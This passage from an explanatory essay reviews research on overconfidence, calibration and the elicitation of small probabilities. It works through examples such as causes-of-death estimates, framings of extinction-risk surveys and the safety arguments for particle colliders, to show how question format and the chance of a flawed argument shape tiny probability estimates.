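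Brenner and colleagues thought it more promising to study predictions that people make anyway, such as doctors' diagnoses of pneumonia, where nobody selects the cases to be surprising. They noted that doctors making these diagnoses and economists forecasting recessions were both overconfident. In their own experiment, they asked 39 Stanford students to predict how other students with a given personality profile had answered questions such as whether they enjoyed gambling. Some predicted one person's answer and said how sure they were. Others estimated what percentage of students with that profile had given a particular answer. Both groups were almost equally overconfident, with average confidence of 72.1% and average accuracy of 59.6%, so asking for frequencies did not eliminate overconfidence.

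Evidence for a particular mental cause is weaker. One popular explanation is that people search their memory mainly for reasons their answer is right. An early experiment supported it, but Sieck and colleagues (2007) report that other researchers have struggled to repeat the result.

### How random error creates overconfidence

Before psychologists studied calibration with quizzes, many studied how people revise their opinions when they get new evidence. In those experiments people seemed too cautious, with estimates that stayed too close to the middle of the scale. Quiz studies found the opposite. In *Simultaneous Overconfidence and Underconfidence*, Erev, Wallsten and Budescu (1994) reanalysed three studies and obtained both results from the same data.

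Whether people look overconfident or underconfident depends on how researchers group the judgements. They can group claims by their true probability and average the probabilities people gave, or group claims by the probability people gave and count how many were true. Random error in the judgements tends to make people look underconfident with the first method and overconfident with the second.

An invented example shows how this works for very small probabilities. An expert judges 1,000 claims. The true chance is 0.001%, or one in 100,000, for 900 of them and 50% for the other 100. The expert mistakes one in ten of each kind for the other.

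| Probability the expert gives | Claims with a true chance of 0.001% | Claims with a true chance of 50% | Expected number that come true | Share that come true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001% | 810 | 10 | 5.0 | 0.6% |
| 50% | 90 | 90 | 45.0 | 25% |

Claims that the expert puts at 0.001% come true about 0.6% of the time, or about 600 times as often as the expert expects. Almost all of this excess comes from the ten misjudged claims. The 810 claims that the expert judged correctly would produce, on average, only one true claim in about 120 such exercises.

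The expert has no tendency to dismiss claims. The error rate is the same for both kinds of claim, but unlikely claims are more common, so the expert rates 90 claims too high and only 10 too low. If we group the same judgements by the claims' true chances, they even look underconfident, because claims with a true chance of 0.001% get an average probability of 5%, since one in ten of them gets 50%.

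Noise may therefore explain the error without any bias on the expert's part, but the stated number is still wrong. Somebody who hears "one in 100,000" from this expert doesn't know whether the claim is one of the 810 or one of the 10, and should treat it as having a chance of about one in 160. Brenner and colleagues make the same point with a lawyer who tells a client that her chance of winning is 99%. If the lawyer wins only 75% of such cases, the client has reason to be upset, even if the errors were random.

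Even rare mistakes can make very low probabilities much too low. If the expert confused only one claim in 1,000, those given 0.001% would still come true more than six times as often as stated. To keep the figure within a factor of two, the expert would have to confuse fewer than about one in 5,500. It makes no difference whether the cause is a misread table or a flawed argument. The size of the correction depends on how many of the claims being judged are plausible. If none of the 1,000 claims had a 50% chance, every claim that the expert put at 0.001% would have that probability.

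Juslin and colleagues fitted a model of random error to nearly 40,000 quiz answers from their laboratory. They assumed that people's underlying confidence was sound but that the numbers people wrote down were off by random amounts, with a standard deviation of about 14 percentage points. The model's results were close to the observed ones, typically differing by 3 points. This doesn't prove that the model is right, but it does show that those data can be explained without assuming a bias.

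But noise can't explain everything. Brenner and colleagues point out that average confidence minus average accuracy is the same however researchers sort the answers. Random errors mostly cancel out in these averages, except near the ends of the scale, where they can go in only one direction. The 9-point gap on selected questions therefore needs another explanation, either misleading questions or a real bias. Harvey (1997) concluded that some overconfidence remains even when researchers avoid misleading questions, and complained that supporters of the noise theory were using the word "overconfidence" for a different phenomenon.

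Juslin and colleagues note that noise and overconfidence are especially hard to tell apart on a scale from 0% to 100%. Random error moves some ratings that would otherwise be less extreme close to 0% or 100%, so the ratings there look too extreme, just as they would if people were overconfident. The security officials in Friedman's survey used such a scale, so noise could explain some of the gap between the 90% they stated and the 57% that proved true. It would still be unwise to assume that a claim they rated at 90% has a 90% chance of being true.

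### Can a rational person look overconfident?

Dorst goes further than the noise theorists and argues that even someone who reasons perfectly can produce the pattern. Dorst thinks that whether people are irrational depends on how confident they ought to have been given the evidence available at the time, which calibration studies don't measure.

A person's confidence can be rational and still differ from the share of their answers that are true. In one of his examples, an urn contains 60 coins with two heads and 40 with two tails, and somebody will draw one coin and toss it ten times. Before the draw, the rational probability of heads is 60% for every toss. But all ten tosses will land the same way, so a rational person is certain to be badly calibrated. An earlier draft, *Overconfidence in Overconfidence* (2020), describes a way to make anyone look overconfident, in which a tester takes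 a set of claims on which the person is perfectly calibrated, secretly removes all the true ones, and uses the rest as a test.

Dorst's main argument is about tests that turn out to be hard. He imagines a woman called Bianca who can tell from the markings on old coins exactly how likely each was to land heads. Her confidence always equals the coin's true bias, so nobody could do better. Dorst simulated many tests with biases from 50% to 100%. Bianca was perfectly calibrated over all the tests together, but her average confidence was 72.7% on tests where she happened to get only 60% right, and 77% on tests where she got 90% right. She showed the hard-easy effect without misjudging any coin's bias, because on the "hard" tests unusually many coins had landed the wrong way, which she could not have foreseen.

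When Dorst compared this simulation with his city quiz, real people did much worse than Bianca, though they were less irrational than a comparison with perfect calibration would suggest. Luck is also a poor explanation for the 12-point gap over the whole quiz. If the 190 pairs were independent, chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in a thousand quizzes. They aren't independent, though, since somebody with the wrong idea about San Jose could get many pairs wrong, so rational people could do this badly more often than that figure implies.

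Dorst's argument is a good reason not to call somebody irrational because of one bad set of results, but a much weaker reason to trust their numbers. Someone with an outdated geography textbook may reasonably be 95% sure of what it says, but anyone who knows that only 70% of its claims are still correct should be 70% sure of any one of them. Dorst accepts this, and describes calibration scores as an excellent guide to how wrong past judgements were and how to improve on them.

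### Overprecision outside two-option quizzes

Don Moore's research offers the best reason to think that some of the bias is real. Moore and Healy concluded that overprecision is more persistent than overestimation or overplacement. Moore and Sandy Campbell later found that economists were badly overprecise even though no quiz writer had chosen their questions, since they forecast the same few quantities every quarter. An unexpected recession can make nearly all of them wrong at once, as with the coin from Dorst's urn, but this is a less convincing explanation for a survey that has run for decades.

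Even Juslin and colleagues accept that people are more overconfident when they give ranges for unknown quantities than when they choose between two answers. They attribute most of the difference to random error, which affects ranges more. But they also report that people stay too close to their first guess, a modest bias that random error doesn't explain.

In an online discussion, Dorst doubts how much studies of ranges can show, because most don't reward people for giving the range they really believe in. He notes that Moore shares this concern. Someone asked for a 90% range may give a narrower one because it seems more informative. For example, telling a guest that dinner will be ready "between six and midnight" is accurate but not helpful.

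*A Behavioral Demonstration of Overconfidence in Judgment* avoids this difficulty by using a method in which people don't state a range or a probability. The method relies on the fact that the less certain people are, the more room they should leave for the worse kind of mistake. A traveller who isn't sure how long it takes to get to the airport should leave much earlier than her best guess suggests, since missing the flight is worse than waiting at the gate. If she leaves only five minutes earlier, she is acting as though her guess were very accurate. The experimenters varied the consequences of guessing too high and too low, and found that people adjusted their estimates less than they should have given how much they knew. This can't have come from misusing a probability scale, because people weren't given one, but some of them may have been unsure and bad at working out how large an adjustment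 they needed.

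## Why small probabilities depend on how the question is asked

In calibration studies, events that people consider very unlikely happen more often than they expect, which suggests that people generally set small probabilities too low. But when researchers ask about events that really are rare, people usually give probabilities that are too high. Changing the question can also move the same person's answer from a few percent to one in many millions.

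### Rare causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, asked 74 people how many Americans died each year from each of 41 causes. To give them a sense of scale, the researchers told 40 of them that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year, and told the other 34 that electrocution killed 1,000. The table shows some of the results. The estimates are geometric means, a kind of average that a few huge answers can't dominate.

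| Cause of death | Actual deaths per year | Estimate by people told about vehicle accidents | Estimate by people told about electrocution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 | 88 |
| Fireworks | 6 | 331 | 77 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 | 463 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 | 333 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 | 1,019 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 | 4,737 |

Both groups overestimated deaths from the rarest causes and underestimated deaths from the most common. Botulism, a form of food poisoning, killed about two people a year in a population of 205 million, so an American's chance of dying from it in a given year was about 1 in 100 million. The estimates imply a chance of 1 in 540,000 in one group and 1 in 2.3 million in the other. The groups' tasks differed only in the example they saw, yet the group with the smaller example gave lower estimates for 34 of the 41 causes.

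People were better at ranking causes of death by frequency than at estimating how much more common one was than another. In another experiment, 111 students and 77 members of the League of Women Voters saw the causes in pairs, picked the more common one and said how many times more common it was. They generally picked correctly when one cause was at least twice as common as the other. But the median student's ratios were wrong by an average factor of 22.5, with some too low and others too high. Participants thought asthma killed only slightly more people than botulism, when it killed over 900 times as many. The students thought vehicle accidents killed 356 times as many people as diabetes, when the true ratio was 1.4.

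Difficulty with large numbers can't be the whole explanation, because other students compared how often words appear in print and did not underestimate large ratios. People see far more words than deaths, so ignorance of death rates is a likelier explanation. Someone who knows little about 41 causes of death will give fairly similar estimates for all of them, which will be too high for the rarest causes and too low for the most common.

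Lichtenstein and colleagues also thought that people overestimated dramatic causes of death, such as homicide and tornadoes, because the news covers them heavily. This became one of the best-known claims in research on risk, but Pachur (2024), in *The perception of dramatic risks*, could not confirm it in later data from Germany and Switzerland. The media gave dramatic causes too much attention in both countries and in the United States, but only the original American participants reliably overestimated them. Pachur compared people's rankings of the causes rather than their numerical estimates, so his result doesn't contradict the finding that estimates for very rare causes are far too high.

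Random error has a similar effect, because near 0% it mostly pushes estimates up. *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy* calls this an "end-of-scale effect". People can overestimate small chances even when memory and news coverage hardly matter. Barron and Yechiam (2009), in *The coexistence of overestimation and underweighting of rare events*, describe an experiment in which participants watched a door on a computer screen open and close, and estimated the chance that an icon would get through. The participants overestimated small chances of both success and failure.

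These findings are compatible with overconfidence. Lichtenstein and colleagues sorted judgements by true frequency, whereas calibration studies sort them by stated probability, and the two methods can give opposite results. When a forecaster says "one in a million", the calibration studies are the better guide. It would be a mistake to infer from people's overestimation of rare events that the real chance must be even lower.

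Averages can also exaggerate how much people overestimate small probabilities. Barron and Yechiam cite a survey in which teenagers put their chance of dying in the near future at 18.6% on average, when the real figure was 0.04%. But a typical teenager may have expected a much lower risk. The average would have been about the same if 37% had written "50%" to mean "I have no idea" and the rest had written 0%.

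People may not act on the probabilities they state. In Barron and Yechiam's first experiment, 24 students chose 100 times between two buttons. With one they always lost 3 points, and with the other they lost 20 points on 15% of presses and nothing otherwise, so the average loss was the same. In the second half of the experiment, the students also estimated the chance that the next press of the risky button would lose them 20 points. Their average estimate was 27%, which would make that button's expected loss 5.4 points, yet they chose it 80% of the time. The experiment shows that people can overstate a risk and still behave as though it were smaller than it is, although it tested a 15% chance, which is much larger than one in a million.

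### Opposite claims and detailed descriptions

People also tend to give too much probability to whatever claim they are asked about. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman asked some security officials for the chance that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and asked others for the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. The two claims can't both be true, so the average answers should have added up to no more than 100%. Across 280 questions of this kind, they added up to 110% on average, and to more than 100% for 244 of the questions.

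The excess is about 5 percentage points per claim, which matters little for a claim with an even chance of being true. If people added 5 points to a claim with a true chance of 1 in 10,000, their estimate would be about 500 times too high. But Friedman's questions weren't about events this rare, and the excess might be much smaller for such events.

Friedman suggests that people may tend to agree with statements put to them, in addition to finding it easier to imagine a claim as true than as false. He gives the example of American intelligence analysts who concluded in 2002 that Iraq was importing aluminium tubes to enrich uranium. The tubes were for conventional rockets. Friedman recommends that analysts estimate the chance of each possible use, so that they don't concentrate on the one they were asked about.

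In *Support Theory* (1994), the psychologists Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler explained why such details of wording matter. They proposed that people judge descriptions of events, and that two descriptions of the same event can seem more or less convincing. They called the strength of the evidence that comes to mind for a description its support, *s*. When people compare a claim A with an alternative B, their probability for A is

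*P*(A) = *s*(A) / (*s*(A) + *s*(B)).

Listing the ways an event could happen tends to make people judge it more likely, because the list reminds them of possibilities they would otherwise overlook. Judging each possibility separately tends to increase the total further. In one of Tversky and Koehler's experiments, participants gave a 58% chance that a randomly chosen death was from natural causes. Others judged heart disease, cancer and other natural causes separately and gave them 22%, 18% and 33%. These add up to 73%, although the three categories cover the same deaths.

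The effect can make an unlikely scenario seem more or less likely, depending on which side the questioner describes in detail, even when nobody has learned anything new about it. Suppose a scenario has a support of 1 and everything else has a support of 99, so people give the scenario a probability of 1%. If the questioner describes three routes to it, each with a support of 0.8, its judged probability rises to about 2.4%. If the questioner instead lists ways it could fail to happen, and this triples the support for the alternative to 297, the judged probability falls to about 0.3%.

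Support theory is also consistent with Friedman's result. The officials who read about Boko Haram were given the claim that it had killed more people than ISIS, but they had to work out the alternative, that ISIS had killed more. If a claim has more support when it is stated than when it is left implicit, the two groups' answers would add up to more than 100%.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

Describing an event differently usually changes its estimated probability by a few percentage points or a small factor. A much larger change appeared in surveys connected with a 2022 forecasting tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* describes how experts and superforecasters (people selected for their accuracy in earlier tournaments) estimated the chance of various global disasters. The institute put some of the same questions to 912 college graduates.

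When the institute asked for percentages, the graduates' median estimate was 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. The AI figure was between the superforecasters' median and the experts' median, so the public's view seemed fairly ordinary.

The institute then surveyed people from the same sample again, using a different form. It showed them ten examples of probabilities, such as 1 in 2 for a coin landing tails, 1 in 300,000 for being killed by lightning in a lifetime, and 1 in 10 million for a newborn becoming US president, and asked them to fill in X in "a 1-in-X chance".

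| Event by 2100 | Median as a percentage | Median as "1 in X", beside examples | How many times lower |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 5% | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 2% | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 |

The AI estimate moved by 5.8 units of base-10 log odds, more than the gap between 1% and one in a million. Among 8 billion people, a 2% chance of extinction corresponds to 160 million expected deaths, while a 1 in 30 million chance corresponds to about 270. A government could reasonably spend vast sums to avoid the larger risk and almost nothing on the smaller one.

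The new form changed both the number format and the information people saw, so the comparison doesn't show which mattered more. People may associate "1 in X" with lottery odds and other tiny chances, and percentages with elections and rain. The examples may also have taught them what small probabilities look like, or merely suggested what size of number the researchers expected. Asking the same question again could also have suggested that the first answer was wrong.

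An experiment could separate these effects by randomly assigning people to four groups. Two groups would answer in percentages and two in the form "1 in X", and one group in each pair would see the examples. A further version could use only fairly likely examples, such as the 1 in 6 chance of rolling a five. If people then gave much higher answers, the choice of examples would have caused much of the drop.

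There is some evidence that the examples shown with a question affect the probabilities people give. Ezra Karger, research director of the Forecasting Research Institute, discussed the institute's surveys in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. The institute had also tried a list of example probabilities without the rarest events, and several people gave AI extinction the lowest probability left on the list. Karger said they might have been badly calibrated, or only trying to say the risk was very low, but in either case their number came from the list.

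The percentages aren't obviously better. On a percentage scale, the smallest whole number above zero is 1%, and someone who means one in a million has to write 0.0001%. Many people may put 1% or 2% because those numbers look small. Karger recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself an optimist about AI and put the chance that it would cause human extinction at about 15%. Answers in percentages also vary a lot between surveys. Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, asked another sample of Americans about extinction from AI by 2100. Their most common answer was about 1%, but the median was around 15%, over seven times the median in the institute's survey.

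In an online discussion of the tournament, an employee of the Forecasting Research Institute guessed that the format affected experts and superforecasters less, since most of the experts already had views on the subject and superforecasters are used to working with probabilities. Another commenter replied that even a smaller effect could still change estimates a thousandfold. Karger said in 2024 that the institute hadn't yet tried the second form on either group.

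### Tests on risks with known frequencies

Nobody can check an estimate of the probability of human extinction against statistics, but researchers can test the same question formats on ordinary hazards. *Experimental Tests of Risk Ladders in the Elicitation of Perceived Likelihood* (2015) reports three experiments in which people estimated how likely rare hazards were on different scales, such as "1 in x" and "x in 100,000". The choice of scale strongly affected the estimates, even though the two scales can express the same probabilities (1 in 1,000 is 100 in 100,000). Showing people a set of comparison risks or a risk ladder, a chart that lists familiar risks in order of likelihood with a number beside each, did not reduce this effect.

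The scales may lead people to different numbers because small chances look different on them. On the "x in 100,000" scale, the smallest chance a person can give with a whole number above zero is 1 in 100,000. On the "1 in x" scale, they can make the chance ten times smaller by adding a zero.

Separately, comparison risks tended to reduce gross overestimates of rare events and to change estimates of more likely hazards less. They should therefore make estimates of a risk like death by lightning more accurate. But they did not make people's estimates agree better with their ratings on other scales, so there was no sign that people had become better at telling larger risks from smaller ones.

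Given these results, both the format and the examples probably contributed to the drop in the extinction estimates. The results don't show that 1 in 30 million is the more accurate answer. Examples of rare events lower estimates that are too high, but they may also lower estimates that were about right. For lightning, researchers can tell which has happened by looking up the number of deaths.

The Forecasting Research Institute has been using such checkable events to study how best to ask about small probabilities. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris about a large experiment, led by Pavel Atanasov, that compares several ways of asking. One possible question is how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. After a few hundred people had given forecasts, some ways of asking seemed to produce more accurate answers than others, but Karger warned that this might not hold up with more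 data. He added that researchers didn't know whether people do better on such questions when they think hard or when they give the first number that occurs to them.

### Harms with heavy tails

Taleb (2020) argues in *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* that much of the overestimation psychologists find is spurious, because people care about how much harm an event would do as well as whether it will happen. The size of the harm matters especially when it has a heavy tail, meaning that a few extreme cases account for much of the total damage.

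Suppose two diseases each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of killing more than 10,000 people next year. The first spreads slowly, so if it passes 10,000 deaths, it will kill 11,000 people on average. Deaths from the second follow a power law, in which the chance of exceeding a number *x* is proportional to *x*^(−α). When α is greater than 1, the average death toll in the cases that exceed a threshold *K* is *K* × α/(α − 1). If α is 1.1, that is 11 times the threshold, or 110,000 deaths. Someone who worries ten times as much about the second disease has judged the danger correctly, but a psychologist who interpreted that worry as a probability estimate would think the estimate was ten times too high.

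For the same reason, Taleb objects to comparing Ebola with falls from ladders. The number of people who die falling from ladders changes little from year to year, while an epidemic can grow a thousandfold. We therefore can't learn much about the danger of Ebola from a few years with few deaths, and people who fear the disease more than the statistics seem to justify may be right.

The objection is weaker against the study of causes of death. Lichtenstein and colleagues asked people to estimate how many deaths occurred, not how worried they were, and excluded causes whose death tolls varied greatly from year to year. An estimate of 379 botulism deaths when there were two is hard to justify as a sensible allowance for a heavy tail. But the objection does apply to studies that infer probabilities from people's fears or precautions.

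It is also limited when the question is about extinction, which either happens or doesn't. The enormous harm is a reason to take even a small chance seriously, and it may justify precautions that would be excessive for a lesser danger, but it doesn't make an estimate of 2% more accurate than one of 1 in 30 million. People also still need some idea of likelihood to choose between precautions, because they can imagine far more catastrophes than they could guard against.

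### Interpreting a single small number

If someone with no practice in forecasting gives a scenario a probability of "2%" or "one in a million", we can safely infer only that they think it unlikely. The two numbers differ by a factor of 20,000, but in the institute's surveys, changing the form of the question moved people's median answer by far more than that. If one person says "2%" and another says "one in a million", we can't even tell which of them considers the scenario less likely unless we know how each was asked.

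People seem to compare the probabilities of events more reliably than they estimate them. In the survey, the median estimate of extinction risk from AI was 40% of the median estimate of total extinction risk when participants answered in percentages, and 50% when they answered in the form "1 in X". The "1 in X" format lowered the estimates by a factor of more than half a million but hardly changed the ratio between them. This fits the earlier finding that people can usually tell which of two causes of death is more common even when their numerical estimates are badly wrong.

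Follow-up questions can show whether someone means the probability they give. One in a million is about the chance of getting 20 heads in a row with a fair coin, and 2% is a little more than the chance of getting six. If someone gives a singularity one chance in a million, an interviewer could ask whether they would rather bet on the singularity or on ten heads in a row, which has a chance of about 1 in 1,000. If they hesitate, they don't believe the number they gave.

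## Why a tiny probability is limited by the chance that its argument is wrong

Some very small probabilities come from calculations. A physicist who calculates a probability of one in a billion will get the same figure whatever the wording of the question. But the calculation may contain a mistake, and when the figure is very small, the chance of a mistake can matter more than the figure.

### The formula

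Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, consider a report that puts the chance of some catastrophe at one in a billion. The people who wrote it are fallible, so they have really given the probability of the catastrophe *if their argument is sound*. Call the catastrophe X, and let A stand for the argument being sound. The overall probability of X is then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

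Suppose the argument looks very solid and has only a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious flaw. Suppose also that the catastrophe is unlikely even if the argument is flawed, with a chance of 1 in 1,000 in that case too. Then

P(X) = 0.000000001 × 0.999 + 0.001 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000001.

The total is about one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report, and nearly all of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the catastrophe did happen, the odds would be about 1,000 to 1 that the argument had been flawed. When experts call something impossible, the part of the sum that assumes their argument is sound becomes zero, but the part that comes from a possible flaw stays the same.

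The correction hardly matters for ordinary probabilities, because adding one in a million to a 10% risk makes no practical difference. A flaw could make a calculated figure too high or too low, but Ord and colleagues argue that a figure of one in a billion can be too low by far more than it can be too high. If the true chance is zero, the report was wrong by one in a billion, but if the true chance is 1%, the error was about ten million times larger.

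### How arguments fail

Ord and colleagues divide an argument into its theory, its model and its calculations. To estimate the chance that an asteroid will hit the Earth, an astronomer needs a theory of gravity, a model that says which bodies to include and where they are, and some arithmetic. The theory and the model don't have to be exactly true, only accurate enough for the question. If mistakes in the arithmetic are independent of the rest, then

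P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculations correct).

Lord Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth failed because its theory was wrong. He calculated from the Earth's heat that the planet was 20 to 40 million years old, but nobody yet knew about radioactive decay, which supplies additional heat. The Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954 relied on a bad model. Its designers expected an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15, because they had ignored the contribution of one ingredient, lithium-7. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because of a calculation mistake, in which one piece of software used imperial units and another expected metric ones.

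To estimate how common serious flaws are, Ord and colleagues looked at how often journals retract papers. In a large database of biomedical research, the rate was about 6 in 100,000. A statistical model suggested that it would be between 1 and 10 in 1,000 if every journal got as much scrutiny as the leading ones. People also make mistakes in simple arithmetic. Hospital staff give the wrong dose of a drug roughly 1% to 2% of the time, even though a mistake could kill the patient. A check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, and audits of working spreadsheets found error rates of around 88%.

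These rates measure very different things. A rounding error in a medical paper seldom changes its conclusion, while a retraction usually means that something important was wrong. If we count every slip as a flaw, P(not A) is high, but P(X given not A) must then be lower, because most slips don't affect the conclusion. We would greatly exaggerate the risk if we used the spreadsheet figure for the chance of a flaw and then assumed that any flaw makes disaster likely. Safety reports on frightening subjects also get more checking than ordinary papers. Still, the rates show that a single team can't reduce the chance of error in a long technical argument to one in a billion.

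### The particle colliders

Ord and colleagues tested their approach on the fear that physicists' particle collisions might destroy the Earth. One worry was that a collision might produce strange matter, a hypothetical substance that might convert ordinary matter into more of itself. A 1999 analysis put the chance of producing a dangerous piece of it at the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, in the United States, below 2 in a billion per year. The analysis relied on the fact that cosmic rays cause similar collisions throughout space without destroying the stars. Its argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, over a million times the stated risk.

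The argument turned out to have a flaw. In 2005, when the collider had already been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that the Earth's survival is weak evidence of safety, because nobody would be around to observe its destruction. When they corrected for this, they found a risk of less than one in a trillion per year, which was even lower than the original limit. The case therefore supports both sides, since experts had relied on a flawed argument for years but its conclusion still held after the correction.

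These figures are also easy to misread as estimates. Adrian Kent stresses in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (2004) that the cosmic-ray arguments give upper limits on the risk, and that the evidence is consistent with a true risk of zero. A weak argument for safety may leave the limit high without being evidence of danger.

The Large Hadron Collider near Geneva also raised the worry that it might create tiny black holes. The familiar reply was that cosmic rays produce more violent collisions all the time. But a black hole made by a cosmic ray would be moving so fast that it might pass harmlessly through the Earth, while one made in the collider might be slow enough to stay. In 2008 the physicists Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano responded with several arguments, starting with the argument that tiny black holes should evaporate almost at once. If they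 didn't, they should keep their electric charge, so the Earth would already have stopped many of those made by cosmic rays. If they lost their charge as well, either they would consume the Earth too slowly to matter, or those made by cosmic rays would already have destroyed dense stars that astronomers can still see.

Ord and colleagues admired this approach but thought the remaining risk needed more work. They counted the destruction of the Earth as at least 6.5 billion deaths, the population at the time. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the experiment, the chance of disaster would have to be below about 1.5 in 10 million. Even if the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed, the chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below about 0.15%. They thought it too bold to assume this without further argument.

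*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), a legal paper, likewise attributes most of the upper limit on the collider's risk to the chance that the safety assessment is flawed. The actual risk can be far below this limit, and equals it only if a flaw in the assessment would make disaster certain.

### Inside and outside an argument

Scott Alexander (2010), in *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*, illustrates the same idea with an election. Suppose a model gives the incumbent a chance of winning of more than 999,999,999 in a billion, and you know nothing else about the election. That is the confidence *inside* the argument. Your own confidence, *outside* it, should be lower, because the programmer may have made a mistake or a staff member may have swapped the candidates' names.

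Alexander also suggests that if the model is worthless, you should believe whatever you would have believed without it, which in his example is a 50% chance for each candidate. If there is a 1% chance that the model is worthless, the incumbent's chance of losing is therefore about 0.5%. More generally, an argument with a 1% chance of being worthless can reduce a probability by at most a factor of about 100, however small the number it produces.

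Some people in an online discussion had used the simple cosmic-ray argument, which ignored how fast the black holes would be moving, to put the chance of the collider destroying the world as low as 1 in 10^25. Alexander's most extreme example comes from a creationist, who calculated odds of 10^4,478,296 to 1 against the parts of a living cell coming together by chance and concluded that God must have made it. The arithmetic may well be right, but the calculation assumes that the parts came together completely at random, so we can learn little from it about whether life could have arisen in some other way without God.

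### When the argument fails and the claim is still unlikely

Alexander's rule gives a large correction for the election because each candidate started with an even chance, but many claims start with a much lower probability. Commenters on the security expert Bruce Schneier's blog post *Evaluating Risks of Low-Probability High-Cost Events* (2009) made this point about Ord and colleagues' paper. One imagined publishing a paper to prove that he wouldn't be impaled by a pink unicorn. If one in 10,000 papers is wrong, his might be wrong too, but that doesn't give him a one in 10,000 chance of being impaled.

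The overall probability of catastrophe therefore depends mainly on P(X given not A), the chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed. The table varies only this chance, keeping the argument's figure at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall chance | Compared with the argument's figure |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | about 1 in 2,000 | 500,000 times as high |
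| 1 in 1,000 | about 1 in a million | 1,000 times as high |
| 1 in a million | about 1 in 500 million | twice as high |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion | the same |

If the event's probability, assuming the argument is wrong, is one in a million instead of one in 1,000, the correction shrinks from a factor of a thousand to a factor of two, even if the argument is no more reliable.

Another of Schneier's readers, Rob Adams, invented the "pencilet", a hypothetical disaster in which dropping a pencil fast enough turns all matter in the universe into pencil. He gave the physicists' objections a 1 in 10,000 chance of being wrong, and pencilets a 10% chance of being real if the objections were wrong. He concluded that the expected deaths were in the millions, though his figures give about 60,000. The absurdity comes from the 10%. Ord and colleagues had anticipated this kind of objection and replied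 that *not* dropping a pencil seems just as likely to destroy the world, so the risks cancel out. That may help us decide whether to drop the pencil, but it doesn't tell us how likely the disaster is. A simpler reply seems to be that, without any plausible mechanism, the disaster would be extremely unlikely even if every published argument against it failed.

The collider is a harder case because physicists themselves had proposed the mechanisms for disaster. One reader replied to the sceptics that a flaw would be harmless only if all the reasonable alternative theories also made disaster extremely improbable, and that someone would have to check those theories. Giddings and Mangano's paper partly does this, since each of its later arguments assumes that the earlier ones have failed.

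Separate arguments help greatly if they are independent. If two independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. But if they share an assumption, a flaw in one may make a flaw in the other much more likely. If the second argument has a 10% chance of being flawed when the first is, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in 10,000, a hundred times higher.

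The number of disasters people can imagine also puts some limit on P(X given not A). In the discussion of *Horrible LHC Inconsistency*, a blog post about the collider, one commenter suggested a 1 in 1,000 chance that it would destroy the Earth, because minority views in science sometimes prove right. Another replied that more than a thousand incompatible doomsday theories can't each have a 1 in 1,000 chance, since the total would exceed 100%. Most of them must be less likely than that, but this doesn't tell us which ones, and a theory that follows from serious physics may deserve a far higher probability than average.

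*Advancing Certainty* (2010), by a blogger called komponisto, objects to lowering one's confidence because science has been wrong before. Doubting a model requires reasons, just as trusting it does. Once scientists understand why Kelvin was wrong, they can avoid his mistake, so his failure is weaker evidence about their own calculations. This is fair for mistakes that people already understand, but when the first collider began operating, nobody had noticed the flaw in its safety argument. Komponisto's objection is more convincing about what would happen after a failure, because past mistakes are a reason to think that a safety argument may be flawed, but not to expect one particular disaster.

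### Doubts about the doubts

Any estimate of the chance of a flaw may itself be wrong, and so may any estimate of how wrong it is. In the eighteenth century, David Hume worried that an endless series of such doubts would destroy every belief. In the formula, however, they only change the average value of P(not A).

In the original example, suppose you are 90% sure that the chance of a flaw is 1 in 1,000 but think it may be 1 in 100. The average is 1.9 in 1,000, so the chance of catastrophe rises from about 1 in a million to 1.9 in a million. Now suppose you are only 90% sure that the 1 in 100 figure should get a probability of 10%, and think it might be 50%. The chance of catastrophe rises again, but only to about 2.3 in a million. Adding more doubts of this kind could never raise it above 10 in a million, because you never considered a chance of a flaw above 1 in 100.

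Ord and colleagues apply their argument to their own paper. Suppose a report estimates a probability of one in a billion, and their correction raises it to one in a million. If there is a 90% chance that the correction is mistaken and the report's figure should be accepted, the remaining 10% chance that one in a million is right gives a total of about one in 10 million, a hundred times the report's figure. Someone would have to be about 99.9% sure that the correction was a mistake to bring the total within a factor of two of one in a billion.

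The same arithmetic makes the method easy to abuse, because the highest number in an average can dominate it. In the version of the example where a flaw leaves only a 1 in a million chance of catastrophe, the total is 2 in a billion. If somebody insists on a 10% chance that this figure should be 1 in 1,000 instead, the total rises about fiftyfold, to 100 in a billion, even though they have offered no evidence about the catastrophe.

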